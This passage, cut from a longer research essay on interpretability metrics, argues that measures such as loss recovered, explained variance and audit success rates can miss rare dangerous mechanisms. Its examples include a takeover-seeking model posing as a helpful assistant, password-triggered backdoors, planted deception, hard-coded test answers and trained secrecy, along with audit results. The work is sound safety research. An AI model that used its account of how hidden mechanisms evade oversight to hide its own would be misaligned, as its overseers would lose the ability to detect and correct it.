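Rai and colleagues' clustering shows how the choice of rule changes the list. They combined three variants each of the Mary-and-John task and sequence completion, then grouped the examples by which connections mattered most, which produced seven clusters. A list based on this dataset could justifiably have two entries (the tasks), six (the variants) or seven (the clusters). For smaller mixtures they had to fix the number of clusters themselves, because the automatic rule split the data too finely.

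*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) instead looks for examples on which the model improves at the same moment in training. A sudden improvement is a better reason to draw a boundary than a setting in a clustering algorithm, but this approach needs the training history.

Clusters are still useful for finding behaviours that nobody would have thought to name, but they are much less useful as a denominator. An analyst who uses them that way should report the figure for several settings, along with each cluster's share of the inputs.

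### Capabilities that separate two models

A list can also concentrate on what makes a strong model strong. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one proposal was to choose a task that a large model can do and a smaller one mostly can't, and explain most of the difference. The example was a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview, of which GPT-4 solved about 50% and GPT-3.5 about 20%. An explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40% would be impressive. As a share of the gap, that is

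$$G = \frac{A_{\text{expl}} - A_{\text{small}}}{A_{\text{large}} - A_{\text{small}}} = \frac{40 - 20}{50 - 20} \approx 67\%$$

where $A$ is the share of problems solved. Another version of the proposal asks for 80% of the gap, which here means solving 44% of the problems.

This is loss recovered, except that it uses accuracy instead of loss and the smaller model as the baseline. The scale is much easier to read on the programming problems than on web text. By the dialogue's rough estimate, GPT-3.5 has about 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text, which leaves only 2% of the scale for everything that distinguishes GPT-4. GPT-3.5 solves only two-fifths as many of the programming problems as GPT-4 does.

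The objection in the dialogue was that "a lot of stuff is involved". To solve a programming problem, a model has to read the question, choose a method and write valid code, and a failure at any step gives a wrong answer. GPT-3.5, the baseline, can do some of this too, so explaining those abilities adds nothing to the formula's score. But a circuit inside GPT-4 still has to include them to produce a working program. Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem, since the facts they test are probably spread over many MLP layers.

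I think this is a strong objection to isolating a circuit in the large model.

This objection is weaker against another version of the proposal, in which researchers add what they learned from the large model to the small one and measure how much the small model improves, because the small model then supplies the shared abilities itself.

Either version needs a way to choose tasks. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) runs both models on each question several times and keeps the questions where the larger model's pass rate is higher by a wide margin. With few runs, some of those margins are due to chance. If both models have a 50% chance on a question and get four attempts each, the larger one will lead by at least three successes 3.5% of the time (9/256). If a lead of three were enough to keep a question, about 35 out of a thousand such questions would be kept by chance, so the gap needs to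 be measured again on new runs.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches ordinary text for contexts where one model predicts words better than another. It found that models with 13 billion parameters were better than those with 7 billion at archaic spelling and dialect, among other things. The gap between a weak and a strong model therefore includes many abilities that would not concern a safety team.

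Their cut-offs also affect what gets onto the list. A group of words qualifies if the median difference is above 0.1 in probability or above 1 in log-probability. An improvement from 0.1% to 0.3% on every word passes the second test, but an improvement from 90% to 99% fails both, even though it cuts the total probability given to wrong words by a factor of ten.

### An attempt to rebuild the difference

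Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried something close to the second version, with models of the same size. They compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with "thinking" models that developers had trained further to reason step by step. They wanted to rebuild the difference from parts that a person can understand:

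1. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the thinking model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 features served as categories of reasoning step.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations.
3. They let the base model write the answer while the thinking model read along. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the autoencoder picked a category from the thinking model's activations and the matching vector steered the base model.

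On three sets of mathematics problems, this hybrid closed about 76% of the gap for four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained on another model's written reasoning, it closed 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas copying another model's reasoning adds new ones.

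The 76% is a share of the difference between the base and thinking models, and most of the computation lies outside that difference. The base model still does the algebra, and nobody has explained how. The hybrid also still needs the thinking model to determine when to steer and in which direction.

That help could have a large effect. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that a small base model and a stronger reasoning model disagree markedly on about 8% of output tokens. Letting the reasoning model decide a small number of these tokens closed much of the gap between the models, and in some settings all of it. This required no explanation of any mechanism, so closing a gap is not enough to show understanding. The 11% result is somewhat reassuring about Venhoff and colleagues' method, because those hybrids got the same kind of help and still did badly.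 A control that steers at the same tokens with arbitrary vectors would measure the effect of this help more directly.

Steering experiments have given mixed results. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) strengthened three supposed reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics contest stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20% and 10% with the other two. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell with all three. The experiment was small, and the paper treats steering as an unreliable test of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

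Anyone who reports a share of a gap should also give the accuracies behind it. An error of one point in the explanation's accuracy changes the share by about 3 percentage points when the gap is 30 points, but by 20 when the gap is 5.

### Behaviours missing from the list

Any list leaves out behaviours that nobody has noticed. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed, gives an idea of how often these come up. Take a random sample of $n$ inputs, sort them by the kind of behaviour the model shows, and count the kinds that appear exactly once, $N_1$. The probability that the next input shows a new kind is then roughly

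$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

To see why, we can pick one input from the sample at random and treat it as the last to arrive. Its behaviour would have been new only if no other input showed the same kind, and the chance of picking such an input is $N_1/n$.

Suppose an analyst sorts 10,000 inputs into 400 kinds, of which 50 appear once and 25 appear twice. The estimate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. Its standard error is about $\sqrt{N_1 + 2N_2}/n$, where $N_2$ is the number of kinds that appear twice. In this example, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, so the true value is probably between 0.3% and 0.7%.

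The estimate assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. It also depends on how finely the analyst sorts inputs into kinds, because splitting kinds into narrower ones creates more that appear only once, which raises the estimate. An algorithm that fixes the number of clusters beforehand is unsuitable because it forces an unfamiliar input into an existing cluster.

If kinds of behaviour are defined very finely, the share of new behaviour could stay high for a long time. The table applies Michaud and colleagues' theory, again assuming one quantum per prediction and an endless list of quanta. One column uses the exponent they predicted from the loss of the Pythia models. The other uses their estimate from cluster sizes, which they consider very uncertain.

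| Sample size | Next use is a new quantum, predicted exponent (1.083) | Next use is a new quantum, measured exponent (1.24) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 55% | 18% |
| 10 million | 32% | 5% |

A low estimate means that unseen kinds together make up few inputs, but there could still be many of them. The analyst's 0.5% could consist of 50 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 inputs or 5,000 kinds that each occur once in a million, a hundredfold difference in the number of mechanisms left to explain.

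The estimate also doesn't limit the harm that behaviours missing from the sample could do, because it is the same whether such a behaviour is a spelling quirk or sabotage. A behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs has a 99% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000, but if the model answers 100 million requests a day, it will occur about 100 times a day.

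## Why a high share of loss can leave rare dangerous behaviours unexplained

A behaviour that is too rare to turn up in a sample also has almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose a model does something dangerous at one token in ten million, and an explanation of the model leaves out the mechanism responsible. Suppose also that the explanation's loss on each of these tokens is 10 nats higher than the model's. That is a bad miss, since it means that where the model gives the token 90%, the explanation gives it about 0.004%. The effect on the average loss is still only

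$$10^{-7} \times 10 = 10^{-6} \text{ nats}$$

A loss published to two decimals can't show this, because its last digit is worth 10,000 times as much.

A rare dangerous behaviour is just as easy to miss when measuring loss recovered. In the four-layer model that Goodfire decomposed, the gap between uniform guessing and the full model is about 8.1 nats. An explanation that recovers 99.99% of this gap leaves 0.00081 nats unexplained, which could include about 800 separate behaviours that each account for about 0.000001 nats. At 99.9%, it could include about 8,000.

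The table keeps the cost at 10 nats and varies the frequency $p$. The last column is $\ln 20 / p$, or about $3/p$.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Effect on average loss (nats) | Share of an 8.1-nat gap | Tokens needed to see it once with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.012% | 30,000 |
| 1 token in 1 million | 0.00001 | 0.00012% | 3 million |
| 1 token in 10 million | 0.000001 | 0.000012% | 30 million |
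| 1 token in 1 billion | 0.00000001 | 0.00000012% | 3 billion |

A much worse prediction would hardly change these numbers, because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token. If the explanation gave the token a probability of one in a trillion, the loss on it would rise only from 10 nats to about 28. Loss also doesn't measure the harm that the behaviour does. A token that begins a command to delete a company's backups adds no more loss than an unusual surname given the same probability.

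Leaving a long behaviour unexplained may also add little to the loss. Suppose a hidden trigger makes a model write 200 lines of insecure code. Researchers measure the loss by giving the explanation the real text up to each token and using it to predict the next one. Once the text contains a few insecure lines, an explanation that covers only ordinary coding may continue in the same style. Most of the added loss then comes from the few tokens where the model switched to insecure code.

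Converting the loss into training compute stretches the scale near 100%, but not nearly enough. With the earlier example curve ($\beta = 0.3$, $r = 0.5$), an extra 0.000001 nats of loss lowers pretraining compute recovered from 100% to 99.9993%.

The average loss won't reveal the behaviour even if the sample contains it. Thirty million tokens should include about three instances, which together add 30 nats of excess loss. If the explanation's loss averages 0.1 nats above the model's, the total excess over the same tokens is 3 million nats. An analyst would do better to sort the tokens by excess loss and read the worst ones. The list could be long, since 300,000 tokens with an excess of 10 nats each could make up that total, but the three instances should be on it.

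### A system that is helpful until it has a chance to take over

In a forum post, Vojtech Kovarik considered a case where the frequency of the dangerous behaviour is zero. He imagined a misaligned superintelligence, X, that pretends to be a helpful assistant, A. X acts exactly as A would unless it could take over the world. The explanation "X is behaving as A" then accounts for 100% of the loss on any text without such an opportunity, but using X would still be fatal.

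Kovarik allows one exception: running the explanation in place of the system. Only A would then run, with no hidden plans. But current explanations perform too badly for this. Bushnaq guesses that most sparse autoencoders recover between 1% and 10% of the original model's training compute, or less. An autoencoder also leaves most of the network running, so it doesn't replace the whole system.

So a useful figure would have to cover most of the loss on the inputs that matter. Kovarik thinks nobody can tell in advance which inputs those are, and concludes that researchers would have to explain all the loss on all possible inputs before they could rely on the metric to detect a misaligned superintelligence.

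The underlying problem is that loss depends only on a network's outputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two small networks that have random noise. One has feedback connections and the other passes its signal along a chain. For every input, they have the same distribution of outputs at the moment when the experimenter reads them, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output can tell them apart. An experimenter who also records one unit inside the network needs about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network, and one who records all four units needs about four.

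He and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Take some claim about a mechanism, and consider every alternative mechanism that would make the claim false. Let $D^*$ be the KL divergence per trial between the results that the real mechanism produces and those of the closest alternative, under the best choice of experiments. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, an experimenter who wants an error probability of at most $\alpha$ needs at least

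$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. For the claim that X has no plan to take over, the closest alternative is an identical assistant that has one. If every test input is ordinary text and the experimenter reads only the outputs, the two produce the same results, so $D^* = 0$.

When He and colleagues left one of the four units unrecorded, networks whose parts were integrated very differently gave identical recordings. An auditor who examines nearly all of a model could likewise fail to tell very different models apart if the relevant mechanism is in the unexamined part.

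Language models with similar results can also differ internally. He et al. compared GPT-2 Small with five models of the same architecture on the Mary-and-John task, which all six answered correctly at least 98.9% of the time. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer in more than 90% of tests. GPT-2 Small needed three heads, and each of the other five models needed two.

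### Why a high share of loss might still be informative

Commenters under Kovarik's post replied that interpretability researchers want to understand X's internals, so "X is behaving as A" isn't the kind of explanation they are looking for. A good account of X's circuits, they said, would include a node for "can I take over the world". On this view, the percentage measures how far the work has progressed, and the content of the explanation would reveal the danger.

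One reply added that explaining a high share of the loss in terms a person can understand would be an impressive achievement, at least for tasks where nobody already knows an algorithm. For a task like sorting a list, a programmer can write down a method that gives the right answers without looking at the network. For such tasks, the reply recommended using causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs, to check that the network actually uses the proposed method.

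Kovarik accepted much of this. He had claimed that the share of loss explained isn't a good metric, and he revised that to say it isn't enough for guarantees.

According to the most ambitious reply, researchers who explained 99.9% of the loss of an AI trained on one fixed distribution of data, and validated the explanation inside the network, would probably understand almost everything interesting that training had put there. This would include any mechanism for deception, because in most stories about deceptive AI the system reasons about its situation on a fairly large share of inputs. The reply allowed for two exceptions. The crucial mechanism could be in the unexplained 0.1%, or it could have come from something other than ordinary training, such as a person planting a backdoor.

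The thread also mentions mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses explanations without requiring anyone to understand the model. Researchers take an explanation that holds on ordinary inputs and raise an alarm whenever the model does something the explanation doesn't account for. A mechanism missing from the explanation is then less of a problem, because it should set off the alarm the first time the model uses it.

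Whether this works in practice depends on the number of false alarms. If the dangerous behaviour occurs at one token in ten million and the detector wrongly flags one token in 100,000, there will be 100 false alarms for every occurrence of the behaviour. Explaining a higher share of loss could help, since an explanation with fewer errors on ordinary text should produce fewer false alarms.

### Mechanisms that always run and mechanisms that wait

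The argument about 99.9% works best for a model whose deceptive reasoning shapes its everyday answers. Suppose that at one token in ten, a model works out what its developers want to see and chooses its words accordingly. If leaving this reasoning out of an explanation raises the loss by 0.5 nats on each of those tokens, the average loss over all tokens rises by 0.05 nats. With a gap of 8.1 nats, an explanation that recovers 99.9% can be at most 0.0081 nats short, so researchers can't reach 99.9% without explaining most of this reasoning.

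But if leaving the mechanism out raises the loss by only 0.05 nats each time, the average increase is 0.005 nats and the whole mechanism fits within the unexplained 0.1%. This could easily happen if honest and deceptive reasoning lead to nearly the same words.

A mechanism can also run on every input without affecting any output. For example, a model might constantly check whether it could take over and, on ordinary text, always get the answer no. Since the answer never changes, the model's predictions never depend on it, and an explanation that omits the check can recover 100% of the loss.

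Validating an explanation inside the network doesn't necessarily help. Causal scrubbing would replace the result of the check with its result on another input, which is also "no". Setting the activations to zero might reveal the check, but only if the later layers treat zero differently from "no". A researcher who studies the network's components one by one has a better chance of finding the check, because they are active and visibly compute something. The reply therefore doesn't account for the possibility that the model often reasons about deception but little of the loss depends on that reasoning.

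A mechanism that activates only on a trigger is harder still, because it may do nothing on ordinary text. A designer can make the trigger as rare as they like. A password of five tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,277, has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible values, so no evaluation set will contain it by accident.

A parameter count would include the weights that respond to the password, which is one advantage over loss. But researchers often drop inactive parts from the denominator. For example, a piece of Goodfire's model that is fully important at one token in ten million, and irrelevant at all others, would count as dead because its average importance is a tenth of the cut-off.

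### How autoencoders treat rare features

Averages also affect which features an explanation contains. Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for reconstructing activations well on average, and a feature for something rare improves that average only slightly, so the autoencoder may not learn one. Nobody can check this directly on a real model because its true features are unknown.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got around this by making artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

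$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random strength. About 20 features were active at a time.

In one version of the experiment, all features were equally common, and in the other, their frequencies had a long tail, as they seem to have in real models. The most common features in the long-tailed version were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. Each tenfold range of frequency in between had the same number of features.

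Korznikov and colleagues then trained four current designs of sparse autoencoder. They gave each one a dictionary of 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, which matches the ground truth. They counted a true feature as found if its cosine similarity to the closest direction in the dictionary was above 0.8 (identical directions score 1).

| Autoencoder design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
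|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When feature frequencies were long-tailed, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so that score alone could not show that one had found about five times as many features as the others. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. The Matryoshka design found a few more of moderate frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

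The effect of rarity is clearest in the TopK row. That design found nearly all the features when they were equally common, but missed more than half when only the frequencies changed. Rarity can't fully explain the other three results, because those designs did even worse with equal frequencies, while still explaining about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on how many features can be active in each sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

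One could object that 71% isn't a very high score, and that an autoencoder with 95% would have to include the rare features. The frequencies in this experiment show why it wouldn't. Each feature contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active, so the most common share $s$ of the features accounts for about

$$\frac{1 - 10^{-4.3 s}}{1 - 10^{-4.3}}$$

of the variance. The exponent 4.3 comes from the range of frequencies, since the most common features are $10^{4.3}$, or about 20,000, times as common as the rarest. The top 9% of features account for about 59% of the variance and the top half for 99.3%. A dictionary could therefore lack 1,600 of the 3,200 features and still explain 99% of the variance. Even the rarest of these features is about 30 times as common as a behaviour that occurs once in ten million tokens.

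These activations don't come from a language model, so the experiment can't measure how much the missing features would increase the loss. Loss could give a rare feature more weight than variance does if the feature has a large effect on the output whenever it is active. But loss is still averaged over all inputs, so the feature's weight still depends on how often it is active.

An autoencoder can also miss features that are quite common. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The first feature has one dimension to itself, and the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. If their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two partly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder computes strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reproduce the activation perfectly, even though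 the autoencoder has missed the third feature and reduced the second, which is the strongest, to a fifth of its true value.

Cui and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder with a large enough dictionary can recover every feature when all of them are extremely rare, because two features are then almost never active together. The proof doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will recover a rare dangerous feature in a real model, because it assumes that all features are equally rare, and in a real model that feature has to compete with thousands of common ones.

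Other quality scores may be no better than explained variance at showing whether an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with versions in which some parts had to stay at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored almost as well:

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
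|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is slightly less damning than it looks, because in one of the restricted versions each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Training could still choose a perpendicular component of up to 0.6, which allows a lot of freedom in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. Even so, an auditor can't infer from a high interpretability score that the dictionary is complete, since the score is based only on the features the autoencoder found.

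### Learning rare features at the same speed

Part of the trouble with rare features is that ordinary training learns them slowly. Take a single feature that doesn't overlap with any others, has true direction $\varphi^*$ and is active in a share $p$ of samples. The autoencoder's current guess $\varphi$ improves only when the feature is active, so its average movement is roughly

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = \eta\, p\,(\varphi^* - \varphi)$$

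where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the long-tailed frequencies above, the rarest features would take about 20,000 times as long to learn as the most common ones.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, BeFOND, that corrects for this. It keeps an estimate of how often each feature is active and in effect divides the feature's update by that estimate. This cancels the $p$, so rare and common features improve at the same rate close to the solution.

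BeFOND also changes how the autoencoder decides which features are active. A standard autoencoder scores all features in one pass, whereas BeFOND refines its scores repeatedly and lets overlapping features compete. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to finding wet grass, which could come from rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, it probably rained, and the sprinkler becomes a less likely explanation. They prove that an encoder which scores each feature with one fixed projection of the activation can't generally make this kind of inference when features overlap.

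On artificial data with known features, BeFOND learned more accurate dictionaries than the standard designs and needed far fewer samples. It also detected rare features with few misses or false positives. BeFOND is the most direct attempt so far to fix the bias that Korznikov and colleagues found.

The evidence from a real language model is weaker on this point. Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on activations from Gemma-2-2B, where it beat the other designs at detecting concepts with single features and at targeted editing. But the partly random autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones on these two tests. Both tests also use concepts that someone chose beforehand, so a method could do well on them without finding rare features nobody has thought of.

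No learning rule can find a feature that never appears in its data. In the concept test, BeFOND matched an existing set of autoencoders after about 6 million training tokens, whereas the originals used 8 billion. But a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens has only a 45% chance of appearing in a sample of 6 million. Someone looking for rare behaviours should therefore use the faster method on more data.

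### Web text and deployment

More data helps only if it includes the kind of situation in which the rare behaviour occurs. Korznikov and colleagues trained their Gemma autoencoders on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. A feature that is active once in ten million tokens would appear about 50 times. In a model that writes software by itself, a feature for deciding whether to hide a failed test from a supervisor might not appear in that text at all, and its frequency there is a poor guide to how often it is active in use.

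Later training widens this gap because it teaches an assistant behaviours that rarely appear on web pages, such as refusing dangerous requests. An explanation can leave out the mechanism for refusals and still score almost as well on web text.

An explanation can even score higher because it omits a mechanism. Suppose a web page contains a question about how to pick a lock, and the next word is "Insert". An assistant that has learned to refuse such questions assigns "Insert" a probability of 1% and assigns 95% to "I", the start of a refusal. An explanation without the refusal mechanism assigns 30% to "Insert" and 5% to "I". Its loss on this token is $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$ nats lower than the model's, so omitting the mechanism raises its loss recovered. If this happened at one token in a thousand, the loss would fall by an average of 0.0034 nats per token, enough to offset the increase from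 omitting 3,400 of the rare behaviours in the opening example.

KL divergence doesn't have this problem, because it compares the explanation with the model instead of with the web page. In the lock example it is at least 2.6 nats, whatever the two do with the remaining probability. Researchers can get the same protection from loss by measuring it on text that the model wrote itself. If the model samples each token $v$ from its own distribution $p$, and the explanation's distribution is $q$, the average excess loss is

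$$\sum_v p(v)\,\bigl[\ln p(v) - \ln q(v)\bigr] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)$$

This holds only if the model samples from its unaltered probabilities, and many products sharpen them to make the output more predictable.

A suitable experiment puts the model in the situation where the behaviour occurs. For instance, He et al. certified a claim about a refusal mechanism by intervening in instruction-tuned models. Web text would have been a poor substitute, since a model only continuing an article has few occasions to refuse.

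Adding a few realistic transcripts to a large set of web pages isn't enough to reveal a rare behaviour if the analyst averages the loss over all the text. Suppose a behaviour never occurs on web text but occurs at one token in 10,000 when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. If missing the behaviour raises the loss by 10 nats each time it occurs, the average loss on agent transcripts alone rises by 0.001 nats. If these transcripts make up 1% of the evaluation set, the overall rise is 0.00001 nats, and the analyst needs 3 million tokens instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. Reporting the loss separately for each kind of text avoids this dilution and requires nothing extra.

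## Counting safety-relevant behaviours

An auditor can list the behaviours that would make a model unsafe and count how many of them researchers can explain. The list can include behaviours that barely affect an average. In the general coverage template, each behaviour $b$ is a unit, its weight is its severity, and its credit $e_b$ is 1 if researchers have found its mechanism and 0 if they haven't. As with tasks, splitting an entry into narrower ones changes the figure.

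### Building the list

The list starts with threats, such as "the model deceives its users". A threat is too vague to test, so the auditor has to turn it into things a model might do in a particular situation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 behaviours planted in language models and defines them at about the right level of detail. One model, faced with a programming problem that has no solution, hard-codes the answers to the tests and presents the result as complete. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

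Each entry needs a test for whether the behaviour is present. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios designed to elicit a behaviour, had a language model score each response from 0 to 10, and counted scores of 5 or more. They compared the resulting rate with the rate for the original model, which may also sometimes flatter users or invent citations.

Each entry also needs a rule for deciding when researchers have found its mechanism. The auditor could require that ablating the parts responsible makes the behaviour much rarer in the test scenarios while leaving other answers mostly unchanged. A written account of those parts should let someone predict which new scenarios will trigger the behaviour.

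Behaviours that the model doesn't seem to have are hard to count. Suppose a list has 20 behaviours, tests find four of them in the model, and researchers have explained two. Coverage is then 50% of the behaviours found, or 10% of the list. An auditor who treats the other 16 as accounted for gets 90%, but that figure depends on the tests having found every listed behaviour the model has. Reporting the numbers listed, found and explained separately is clearer.

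Severity weights can change the figure even more. Suppose the auditor ranks five behaviours from least to most severe: flattery, invented citations, hard-coded tests, a secret political loyalty and tampering with training data. The auditor can weight them equally, by rank (1 to 5) or by powers of ten (1 to 10,000).

| What researchers have explained | Equal weights | Weights by rank | Tenfold weights |
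|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and invented citations | 40% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Tampering with training data | 20% | 33% | 90% |

With tenfold weights, the first row is $11/11{,}111$ and the second is $10{,}000/11{,}111$. People who agree on the order of severity could still disagree about which team has explained more. The steep weights are defensible, since the harm from different behaviours may well differ by factors of a thousand, but they make the figure depend almost entirely on whether the worst behaviour has been explained.

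### Detecting, locating and explaining

An auditor who discovers that a model hard-codes test answers has detected the behaviour. Locating it means finding what it depends on in the input (perhaps the visible test cases) or in the network (perhaps a few features in one layer). Explaining it would require describing how the network computes that it can't solve the problem and how that result leads it to hard-code the answers.

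Only the last of these makes $e_b$ equal to 1. Most published audits measure detection, so their success rates do not measure the share of behaviours explained.

In an early example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams of people examined one model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The result also provides little evidence about internal methods, because developers had trained the model on documents that more or less stated its objective. Sam Marks writes in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) that an auditor who found one of these documents, or got the model to repeat its contents, would immediately understand most of what was going on.

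In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Marks, Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which also uncovered a model's hidden goal. Agents can repeat an audit many times, so Sam Marks proposed using their success rate to measure progress. Researchers would give an agent a new tool and see whether it found more planted behaviours. When he wrote this in August 2025, only one high-quality test model existed for open-ended audits, and his team had used it both to develop and to test the agents.

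### Results from AuditBench

To address that shortage, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of the 14 behaviours in four ways. They trained the model on either documents describing the behaviour or sample conversations showing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to teach it not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

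| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many automatically varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many automatically varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many automatically varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
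| Vectors that steer the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker secrecy training. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and with the stronger secrecy training they lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points.

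Internal tools did help with some behaviours. By chatting alone, the agent found one planted behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, in one of 16 runs on an easy model. It found the behaviour in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with each of two of the questioning tools. Sometimes the agent missed a behaviour even when the autoencoder showed something relevant. In the model that hard-codes test answers, for example, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

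These success rates weight all behaviours equally, and weighting them by severity could change which tool looks best. By chatting alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Averaged over the two behaviours, the success rates are nearly equal, at 60% for chatting and 61% for Petri. If agreeing with mistakes counts five times as much, they become 38% and 63%.

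The rates also limit how much an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose a model has a certain behaviour with prior probability $\pi$, an audit finds the behaviour with probability $r$ if it is there, and the audit never gives a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability that the behaviour is present is

$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{1-\pi r}$$

With $\pi = 10\%$ and AuditBench's best average of 58%, this comes to 4.5%. The odds against the behaviour rise by a factor of $1/(1-r)$, or about 2.4. To raise them tenfold, the audit would have to find 90% of such behaviours. The factor of 2.4 is generous, because a run can count as successful in AuditBench despite nine wrong guesses.

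### Locating the inputs that matter

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) separates locating from predicting more clearly. The researchers trained 720 small models to answer yes or no to a description with ten fields. In one scenario, the question is whether to violate a safety policy, and the fields include the level of oversight and whether logging is on. Each model follows a hidden rule that depends on one to four of the fields. When asked, some models explain their rule correctly and some give a false explanation, while others had no training in explaining themselves.

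An AI agent saw ten of the model's answers and, in most conditions, one other source of information. It then had to predict the model's answers to new descriptions.

| What the agent had besides the ten answers | No trained explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
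| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it answered honestly. Otherwise the best method was relevance patching, which uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each field affects the answer. It scored about 4 to 5 points higher than using the ten answers alone. However, Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program written with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree. It took a vote among all the trees consistent with the ten answers and, without looking inside the network, scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching.

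The method was much better at locating the relevant fields. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which is 100% when an agent names all the right fields and no wrong ones. For rules with four fields and no trained explanation, relevance patching raised F1 from 34% to 57%, but accuracy only from 57% to 61%. The agent often identified the relevant fields without working out how the rule used them. A four-field rule has 15 branching points, and many of them have a numerical threshold that a list of fields doesn't include.

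### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that arose naturally. They sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function's output in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

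Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed the rate by at most 15. The agent could use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. It answered no better with any of the three than it did by reading the conversation alone, although all three had helped in audits of planted behaviours.

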